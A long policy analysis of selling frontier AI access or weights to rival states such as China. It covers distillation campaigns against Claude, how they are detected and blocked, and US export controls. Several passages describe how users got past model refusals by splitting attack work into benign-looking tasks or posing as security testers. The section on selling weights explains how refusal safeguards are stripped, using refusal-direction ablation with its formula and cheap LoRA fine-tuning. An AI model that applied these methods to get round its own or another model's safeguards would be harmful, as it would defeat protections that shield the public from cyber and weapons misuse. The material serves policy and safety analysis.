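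Intelligence agencies could use a model to translate and summarise documents, or to look for connections between people and events. Chinese models can already do much of this. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, found them good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to a translation published by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). CNAS estimated that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It attributed the military's limited use of Chinese models to power demand and slow responses, not lack of ability.

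API access would help with the first of those problems, because the computing happens in the seller's data centre. But an intelligence service that sends its intercepted messages to an American company reveals to that company, and possibly to a US court, what it has collected. A careful service would send only material it did not mind disclosing, such as foreign newspapers and public records, and so would gain some better summaries of open sources.

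In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used the company's Gemini model to research targets, write phishing messages and get help with code. The team had not seen them gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. This judgement covers only the users Google had found, and Google sells the product, but an open-weight model could also serve most of the uses it described.

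### Weapons research

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Such help matters most to small groups without trained scientists. China's government already has plenty of trained scientists, so it would gain mainly speed.

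In biology, a Chinese model may be more useful than an American one. CNAS cited a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 38.6 per cent against a human average of 22.6. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were right. A state laboratory with GLM-5.2 already has a model that has nearly as much scientific knowledge as the best American ones and refuses less often.

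An American model would help more with the mathematics and software behind a weapon. Engineers design missiles, aircraft and warheads with large simulation programs, and the widest gaps outside hacking are in long programming tasks and the hardest mathematics. A customer could ask for help with either without mentioning a weapon. This evidence comes from tests of the models, not from a known weapons project, so it shows where the help would be useful but not that a state has obtained it.

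### Surveillance and propaganda

Police and propaganda departments need to process large amounts of text cheaply more than they need the best model. A censor can sort millions of posts with an open-weight model for a small fraction of the price of a frontier model, and without sending the posts abroad. Open models also write fluent propaganda in many languages. A stronger model might argue more persuasively or plan a longer campaign, but covert campaigns spend their money and effort mainly on staff, fake accounts and avoiding detection.

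In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help with proposals for systems to monitor social media. The users mostly wanted help with paperwork, and OpenAI did not find that its models had run any of the surveillance.

An OpenAI report from February 2026 gives a better test of what refusal achieves. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later returned for help editing progress reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned about the operation because the user had pasted those reports into an American service.

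### Ordinary administration

Most of what a government does with a model is routine, such as answering letters, checking forms and maintaining old computer systems. JPMorganChase's research centre on geopolitics describes China's strategy as increasingly focused on using AI widely, while the United States concentrates on building the most capable models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point about Chinese developers, and attributes their focus on wide use to limits on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. The gap in raw ability between two countries' models, measured in months, is a poor guide to how much a tax office would gain from access.

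Price matters more for form-filling and letters. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and cost, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. A ministry can also download DeepSeek's model and run it on its own network, which no American company offers with its best models. A rival state gains almost nothing by buying American models for this work.

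Old software may be an exception. Governments everywhere depend on programs written in languages that few people still know, and CAISI's PortBench tests a similar task to rewriting them. GPT-5.5 passed 78 per cent of the benchmark's hidden checks, against 44 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state that could use GPT-5.5 would modernise its systems faster, including any that its army shares with civilian agencies.

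### Is a known customer easier to watch?

Both sides of the argument over sales can cite the Claude espionage case. Anthropic did not sell to China, but the group used its model anyway, so the ban did not keep out a state that wanted access. But because the model ran on its own servers, Anthropic was able to notice the campaign in mid-September 2025, trace it over about ten days, close the accounts and warn the organisations affected.

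The case does not show how often companies catch misuse. They can report only the misuse they find, and nobody knows what share of the total that is. Anthropic found this campaign after some of the break-ins had worked. Its monitoring limited the damage, but a group that used Claude less conspicuously might have continued for longer.

Supporters of sales argue that a paying, identified customer would be easier to watch than a hidden one. To catch a hidden user, a company must first work out which accounts belong together. Each of the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba could have looked like a small, unrelated customer. A single contract would put all the requests in one place and give the seller a named person to question. The seller would also learn what the customer normally does, so unusual requests would stand out. A business that depends on the model also has a reason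 to follow the rules.

Government buyers, however, tend to ask for less monitoring. Many want a hosted deployment and a promise that the seller will not store or read their requests. A Chinese ministry would be at least as unwilling to let American staff see its work. A seller that agreed to those terms would know little beyond the customer's name, which would remove most of the advantage.

A dangerous project can also consist of requests that each look harmless. The hackers in the Claude case broke their attack into small technical tasks and said they worked for a security firm carrying out a legitimate test. In November 2025, Google described a similar trick, in which a user linked to China got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. CAISI saw the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but helped with the same sort of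 work when the request did not state one.

A contract makes this easier to catch because the seller can read all the requests together, but it also gives the customer a better excuse. A telecommunications company has good reason to ask how an attacker might enter its network, and the seller cannot tell from the question whether the company will test its own equipment or pass the answer to an intelligence agency.

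Monitoring does not prevent a rival state from gaining a general benefit from civilian use. If a state-owned shipbuilder finishes its commercial designs sooner, its engineers have more time for naval ones. None of the requests breaks a rule, so the seller has nothing to detect. China's policy of civil-military fusion is meant to encourage such transfers from civilian to military work. The benefit depends on how much better the American model is than the Chinese one the shipbuilder would otherwise use, so it is probably small for office work and larger for engineering software.

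The argument for watching also assumes that the rival would do its sensitive work on the account the seller can see. A state could use the contract for routine tasks and keep its hacking on hidden accounts or its own machines. A local model would be the safer choice for most secret work. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese models includes an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2) and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber branch. If the state split its work this way, the seller would see the work that least needed watching and would still have to search for hidden accounts, as it does now.

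OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi from a user it had never agreed to serve, so an AI company can discover some of what a government is doing without selling to it. The case for selling to identified customers is stronger when the buyer is a firm with mainly commercial uses. Such a firm might otherwise buy through a reseller or under a false name, and a contract could make that use visible. A ministry or an army unit has much less to lose by staying hidden.

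## Copying a model through its answers

When a seller closes an account, the customer loses access to the model but keeps the answers it has collected and can still train another model on them. The customer can therefore permanently keep some of the ability it was renting. How closely selling answers resembles selling the model depends on how much ability can be transferred this way and how much the transfer costs.

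### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They first choose prompts, usually tasks that the teacher does well and the student does badly. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects estimates in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these sets of prompts have numbered around a million, and that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get. For example, a prompt about repairing software is most useful if it comes with a working copy of the program, so that the student can practise on it later.

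The developers then send the prompts to the teacher and save its replies. The most valuable part of a reply is usually the reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. The developers filter out bad replies, for instance by running the teacher's code to see whether it works, and may also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts.

The student trains on what is left. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt x and a saved reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

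L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum is larger when the student gives lower probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. A token adds 2.3 to L if the student gave it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.1 if the student gave it 90 per cent. After training on billions of tokens, the student writes much like the teacher, and Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

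Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible token. APIs do not reveal these probabilities, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a rival with only an API account has to train on the text of the answers.

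### What passes to the student

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests a very small student model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with three commercial teacher models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student solved under 1 per cent of school word problems before training, 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on a teacher's reasoning. On harder mathematics problems, it solved 11 per cent after training on final answers alone and only 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning. The near-zero starting score on the word problems suggests that the untrained student often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the large gain may come from learning the expected form of answer.

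A student model's size limits how much it can learn from a larger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion weights for each token, with students of different sizes that learned from it. The student with 32 billion weights scored 94 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 97 for R1, and 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 72. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 in science. Small models seem to learn methods of working more easily than knowledge, probably because they have less room to store facts.

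Training on a model's full reasoning helps even a capable student model a good deal with long programming tasks. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software. According to Xu Chao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the first scored 80.4 per cent and the second 71.8 per cent. Without the student's score before training, it is unclear how much of the gain is kept when a student learns from summaries, but the student trained on them could still repair most of the faults.

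A distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards along with its skills. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the company's own research in which a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. The distilled model's developer has to train it to refuse, and may not bother. CAISI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of ten attack-building tasks is consistent with this, though a model built without any distillation could behave the same way.

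### Why copying saves time and chips

A developer who distils a model avoids repeating many of the failed experiments that went into it. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill such as solving mathematics problems. It also estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. If distillation cut the compute a Chinese company needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

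Copying also saves a Chinese developer's scarce chips, because the seller's chips generate the answers it buys or steals. Lambert argues that getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), Katherine Lambert and Sasha Luccioni complain that claims about the efficiency of distillation rarely count the energy used on the teacher's side. Copied models similarly look cheaper than they are when the cost of training the teacher, which somebody else paid, is left out.

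Distillation leaves out much of the work of building a frontier model. The best models now learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and trains on the ones that succeed. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, and Lambert says that generating them takes most of the compute. A Chinese developer therefore needs its own chips, or chips rented abroad, even if it has many answers from American models. American companies also move ahead again during a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months.

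### What the answers cost

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, to three Chinese developers. If we assume 2,000 tokens per reply and a price of $25 per million output tokens, 16 million replies would total 32 billion tokens and cost $800,000. That excludes the cost of the prompts, the accounts and training the student model.

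Coding sessions are often much longer than 2,000 tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $25 per million, that is $3.75 million to $10 million. A useful dataset can also be far smaller. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At the same price, they would cost $100,000.

Buyers in China may not pay the list price. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell access to Claude although Anthropic blocks the service there. An Gwang-seop's ZDNet Korea column (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, puts the resale price of American models at about a tenth of the official price. At that discount, the 16 million exchanges would cost $80,000. Some resellers pay with stolen cards or use other people's accounts,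 leaving the American seller or the victim to bear part of the cost.

### What Anthropic and the US agencies reported

In a February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. It said it had traced each campaign through network addresses and the technical details of requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month of trying to "free-ride" on American research, in a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

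In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through the roughly 25,000 accounts it described to Congress. By September it was reporting far more, as the table shows.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
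| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ in length, and Alibaba's September total overlaps with its June one, so the columns do not add up to a grand total. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a tougher response, points out that outsiders have not verified the counts. The counts at least suggest that blocking Chinese customers had not ended their access. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

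The counts also include much that is not training data. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba's engineers had Claude help design their training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies under their own brands, while saving at least some of the traffic for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks this user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot sent Chinese military material to an American company without the user's knowledge.

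On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

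The advisory's strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. The evidence given is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because a company can collect a lot of data that improves its models only slightly. Some of the details are also wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after that period, and R1 was released months before either. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the list, but the dates as printed cannot all be right.

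### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which nearly caught up with the leading American models in July, became the test case. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The September advisory also accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

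The dates make the strong form of this claim hard to believe. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June after the government's order and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 17 July, so it had less than three weeks of access to Fable, and it needed some of that time to turn the data into a finished model. Lambert concluded that Fable's answers probably had no effect on K3's training, though they could help train later models.

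The government's claim that K3 is a copy of Fable looks weak on the public evidence, though the agencies may have more that they have not published. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an older and cheaper line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable when discussing that traffic. It names Zhipu as the developer that tried to copy Fable, and says Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. K3 could well have learned something from Opus, since Anthropic counted 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July.

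If a Chinese model's text carries an American model's watermark, or the model identifies itself as an American one, that is evidence that American models' output got into its training data, but it doesn't show how much that output improved the model.

### China's reply, and the sceptics

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

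The ministry has a point about the technique. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on a site where developers share models, found distillation widely used among the year's leading models, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate but object to false identities, stolen credentials and broken contracts. The ministry's reply, as the Global Times reported it, did not address any of these.

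Several American analysts also think that distillation explains less of China's progress than officials in Washington suppose. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents as its own. On this view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers but not halt them. Lambert judged in February that the exchanges Anthropic had counted could meaningfully improve a model but were not crucial, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 were too few to matter. By the summer Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important, because it mostly helps a model get started in a new field and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance.

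The timing supports the sceptics to some extent. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index shows the American lead falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say the Chinese campaigns have been running since at least late 2024. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the documented campaigns, and the lead widened as they continued. This is suggestive at best, because the agencies may have missed earlier copying and the lead might have grown faster without the campaigns.

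On the other side, an article in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The companies' behaviour also suggests that the data was valuable, since Alibaba ran thousands of false accounts for months and Zhipu built a system for cleaning Claude's reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is probably the best available. It is consistent with both views, because distillation can be worth a lot to a company short of chips without being the main reason its models are good. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

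### Hiding the reasoning

Sellers can make their answers less useful as training data by hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from the start, and Google later did the same with Gemini, probably for this reason, according to Lambert. Users see a summary or nothing. Chinese developers responded by looking for requests that would make a model write out its reasoning anyway, and Anthropic found that some worked.

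In October Anthropic announced that it had become much better at preventing distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as counting the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The figure excludes ordinary answers, and presumably also anything taken by accounts that Anthropic has not identified.

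Xu's article describes how the defences work. New customers cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, and for one model only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. Filters block attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of their first attempt.

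These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite their software. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a firm sending a million ordinary requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and would still pay for them. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, worth meaningful revenue, and admitted that doing nothing would have been easier, because people who copy a model are also paying customers. A competitor that needs the income would also be tempted to do nothing.

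The US agencies recommend the more aggressive step of subtly altering answers when a seller suspects distillation. This could spoil a dataset without alerting the buyer, but it could also give a wrong answer to an honest engineer whom the system had mistaken for a distiller. Neither the engineer nor a regulator could easily find out, whereas a customer whose request is blocked at least knows that something has happened.

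### Contracts, blacklists and a bill in Congress

American sellers' terms have long forbidden customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers in the United States once worried about this clause, but knows of no action against any of them. Copyright law may not give the sellers much more protection. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) discusses whether distillation is theft if nobody can hold copyright in a model's output.

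A contract also binds only the parties that signed it. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic has a claim against whoever broke its terms by collecting the records, but it would have more trouble suing SenseTime in a Chinese court over material that may have no owner.

A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would sanction those who copy closed, American-owned models through their answers. Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House on 15 April with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. Both are Michigan Republicans. The government would have to assess the extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, whose names could stay on a State Department website for up to five years. Within 210 days, Commerce would have to decide whether to put them, and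 companies they own at least half of, on the Entity List. The President could also block their property in the United States, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8283*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum on the same problem, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). FDD Action (2026), the think tank FDD's advocacy affiliate, endorsed the bill in June, arguing that distillation lets China get round the chip controls. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, still showed the bill at the committee stage in August.

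An Entity List entry would do less against copying than the bill's supporters imply, because the list mostly doesn't restrict API access. Z.ai was already on the list in June 2026, when, according to Anthropic, it used hundreds of false accounts to collect Claude's reasoning. Blocking a company's property would go further, since it would also stop American firms from selling it their models' answers. But it would mainly deter companies with customers or investors outside China, such as Alibaba. Fedasiuk argues that Washington already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against large-scale fraud without restricting the technique itself.

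### Would open sales make copying easier?

Supporters of sales can point out that the copying goes on anyway. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers, yet it has counted more exchanges with Chinese developers than any other company has disclosed. A ban is also hard to enforce for long. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave covert access to Claude to researchers in countries it does not serve, but the operator was back within days. If a company is going to collect the answers regardless, an open contract would at least let the seller charge full price and know who is asking.

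A company would give up its covert accounts only if open ones suited it better. Resold access costs about a tenth of the list price, and a hidden account comes with no clause against training on the model's answers. A developer could reasonably buy access openly for its ordinary business and keep using resellers to collect answers in bulk. In June, OpenAI had to suspend users affiliated with Alibaba, one of its customers, which is some reason to doubt that open sales would end covert collection.

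An open contract would also let a buyer collect training data without unauthorized access. Moonshot and Xiaomi drew much of their material from their own users' everyday sessions, which look normal because the users are doing real work. A Chinese company that ran a coding assistant on an American model would build up the same kind of record. At 2,000 tokens a reply, it would need only two million replies to reach the 4 billion tokens that sufficed to distil R1. The seller could forbid training in the contract, but it could not see what the buyer did with the saved text. A limit on volume low enough to prevent such copying would make the service useless for most large customers.

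The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the buyer builds models. A Chinese airline or shipbuilder has little use for a distillation dataset, although it could pass one on. Selling to such a company would hardly change what Chinese developers can get. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all train models that compete with the seller's. Selling to them probably makes copying somewhat easier because it gives them a legal source of answers in addition to the covert ones. The legal source matters more as the covert ones become harder to use.

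Hiding a model's reasoning reduces the difference, because a customer who bought access openly would see the same summaries as everyone else. But this protection has to hold across the industry. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's researchers, they turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the protections there were weaker. A seller that opened accounts to Chinese developers while its defences were weaker than its competitors' would attract the copying that the others had blocked.

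## Selling the model itself

A customer who buys a model's weights gets all of its ability, not just the part that distillation would capture. American frontier developers have traditionally kept their weights private, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Selling weights to a rival government would break with that practice. Since November 2026 no entry in the US export regulations has dealt specifically with such sales.

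### What a buyer could do with the weights

The buyer could start with little hardware. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fill one server, have 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights. Each server can answer only a limited number of people at a time, so a government that wanted the model in every ministry would need thousands of them. China is short of advanced chips, but a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory could manage with a few servers. Either would run the model on its own network, where the seller could not see its requests, so monitoring like Anthropic's, which exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, would be impossible.

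The buyer could also drop the safeguards. External filters, such as the one Anthropic trained before it restored Fable in July, are separate programs, so anyone who runs the weights can leave them out. The model's own tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but a buyer can remove it. Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how with 13 open chat models. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model and recorded the numbers it computed internally. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gave a direction r, scaled to length one, that corresponds to refusing. They then changed each weight matrix W that feeds into those numbers to

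W′ = W − r rᵀW

so that the model could no longer produce anything along r. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Further training works too. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals of a Meta model with one chip and less than $200. Developers may have made newer models harder to alter, but a buyer can try as often as it likes with nobody watching.

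A buyer of a model's weights therefore gets a more dangerous product than a customer who uses the same model through an API. The American models, for example, got their high scores in the Chrome hacking test with the sellers' filters switched off.

For a buyer that builds its own models, the weights are also much better than an API for training them. The buyer gets the full reasoning and the token probabilities that sellers withhold from API customers. It pays for electricity and chips instead of tokens, and no seller can block its requests. Alibaba ran thousands of false accounts to collect a poorer version of this training data.

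Nothing technical would stop the buyer from passing the model's weights on to its army, its companies or an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the risk from even one diversion "extreme", because anyone can copy weights with basic equipment and further spread would be hard to prevent. A contract could forbid resale, but the seller would have to detect a breach and then enforce the contract against a foreign state.

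The seller could still withhold updates, and the copy would become less valuable as other models improved. If open models trail the American frontier by four to eight months, within a year the buyer's copy would be little better than a model anyone can download for free. That limits the harm from one sale, though an attacker could do a lot of harm in those months. The limit applies only if the seller stops supplying new versions.

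### Classification 4E091

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS wrote the only US control designed for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

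The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a proxy for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a compute budget before training starts. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes the proxy less reliable. The count left out the collection and curation of training data, so a developer using distillation could probably stay below the threshold while approaching the ability of a model above it.

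Published weights were exempt at any size. Closed models less capable than the best published one were also exempt, since a hostile buyer would have no reason to steal something worse than a free download. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence. The open model could come from any publisher, so a Chinese release could exempt American closed models. If the rule had still been in use in July 2026, Kimi K3 would probably have left only a few American models subject to it.

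| Buyer | Where the weights would go | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| American or French company | The United States or a listed ally | No licence |
| American or French company | Its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates | No licence, if the site met security conditions |
| Emirati, Indian or Polish company | Its own country | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Chinese company | Any country | Licence needed, refusal presumed |

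The list of allies covered 18 places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Everyone else faced a presumption of refusal, so a Polish bank seeking model weights was formally in the same position as Alibaba. The chip rules in the same document were looser and gave countries such as Poland a quota. BIS justified the difference by saying that weights are easy to copy, and a leaked file can reach China from anywhere.

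The rule also covered closed models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US export controls. In principle, a Chinese company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips needed American permission to send it to a third country. The rule put no new restrictions on API access, because BIS wanted foreign users to have the benefits of the models without the weights.

### Why it was never enforced

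Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. It also complained that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks. That complaint is as true of the weight control as of the chip quotas, but it supports a longer list of allies and gives no reason to let weights go to China.

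The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. A company that sent controlled weights to an Emirati customer in that period would therefore have broken a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said its clients were left to make their own judgements about risk.

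Commerce did not use 4E091 even when it wanted to control particular models. Its June letter to Anthropic relied on other powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter covered both the models and access to them. The letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, whereas 4E091 had exempted the regular staff of American and allied companies.

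BIS finally deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule mainly covers rented chips. In announcing it, BIS discussed remote access to chips and servers but did not mention weights, so the only control on weights ended without a public explanation of what, if anything, should replace it.

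### What US law still forbids

Closed weights probably still count as "technology" under the export regulations. Without their own entry on the Commerce Control List, they most likely fall into EAR99, a catch-all category for most ordinary goods, which need no licence for most customers. An American company would still need a licence to send weights to a party on the Entity List, such as Z.ai, or to a military-intelligence agency in China or Russia. Treasury sanctions would block a sale to Iran or North Korea. But a sale to Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list of military companies, would probably need no licence unless the Commerce Department imposed a requirement.

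Commerce could step in with another private letter. The June letter worked within hours because Anthropic was running the models and could switch them off. A letter sent after a customer had copied the weights would achieve nothing, and no general rule requires a seller to tell Commerce about a planned transfer. The June letter has also been withdrawn, so it no longer restricts even the models it named. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal as covering their "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", which is broad enough to include the weights. The main obstacles to a sale are now the seller's own policy and its fear of the government's reaction.

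The regulations also do not cover published information. A developer that could not legally email its weights to Z.ai could post them on a public website, where Z.ai could download them. A law against publishing weights would raise a First Amendment question. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A rule that covered only private sales of closed weights would be easier to defend, because it would not restrict publication.

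### Locked weights on the customer's premises

Sellers already offer to run their models on friendly customers' machines. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on machines in the customer's data centre, including a version with no outside connection. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. If such an arrangement kept the weights secret from the host, it could give a rival government an option between an API account and an outright sale.

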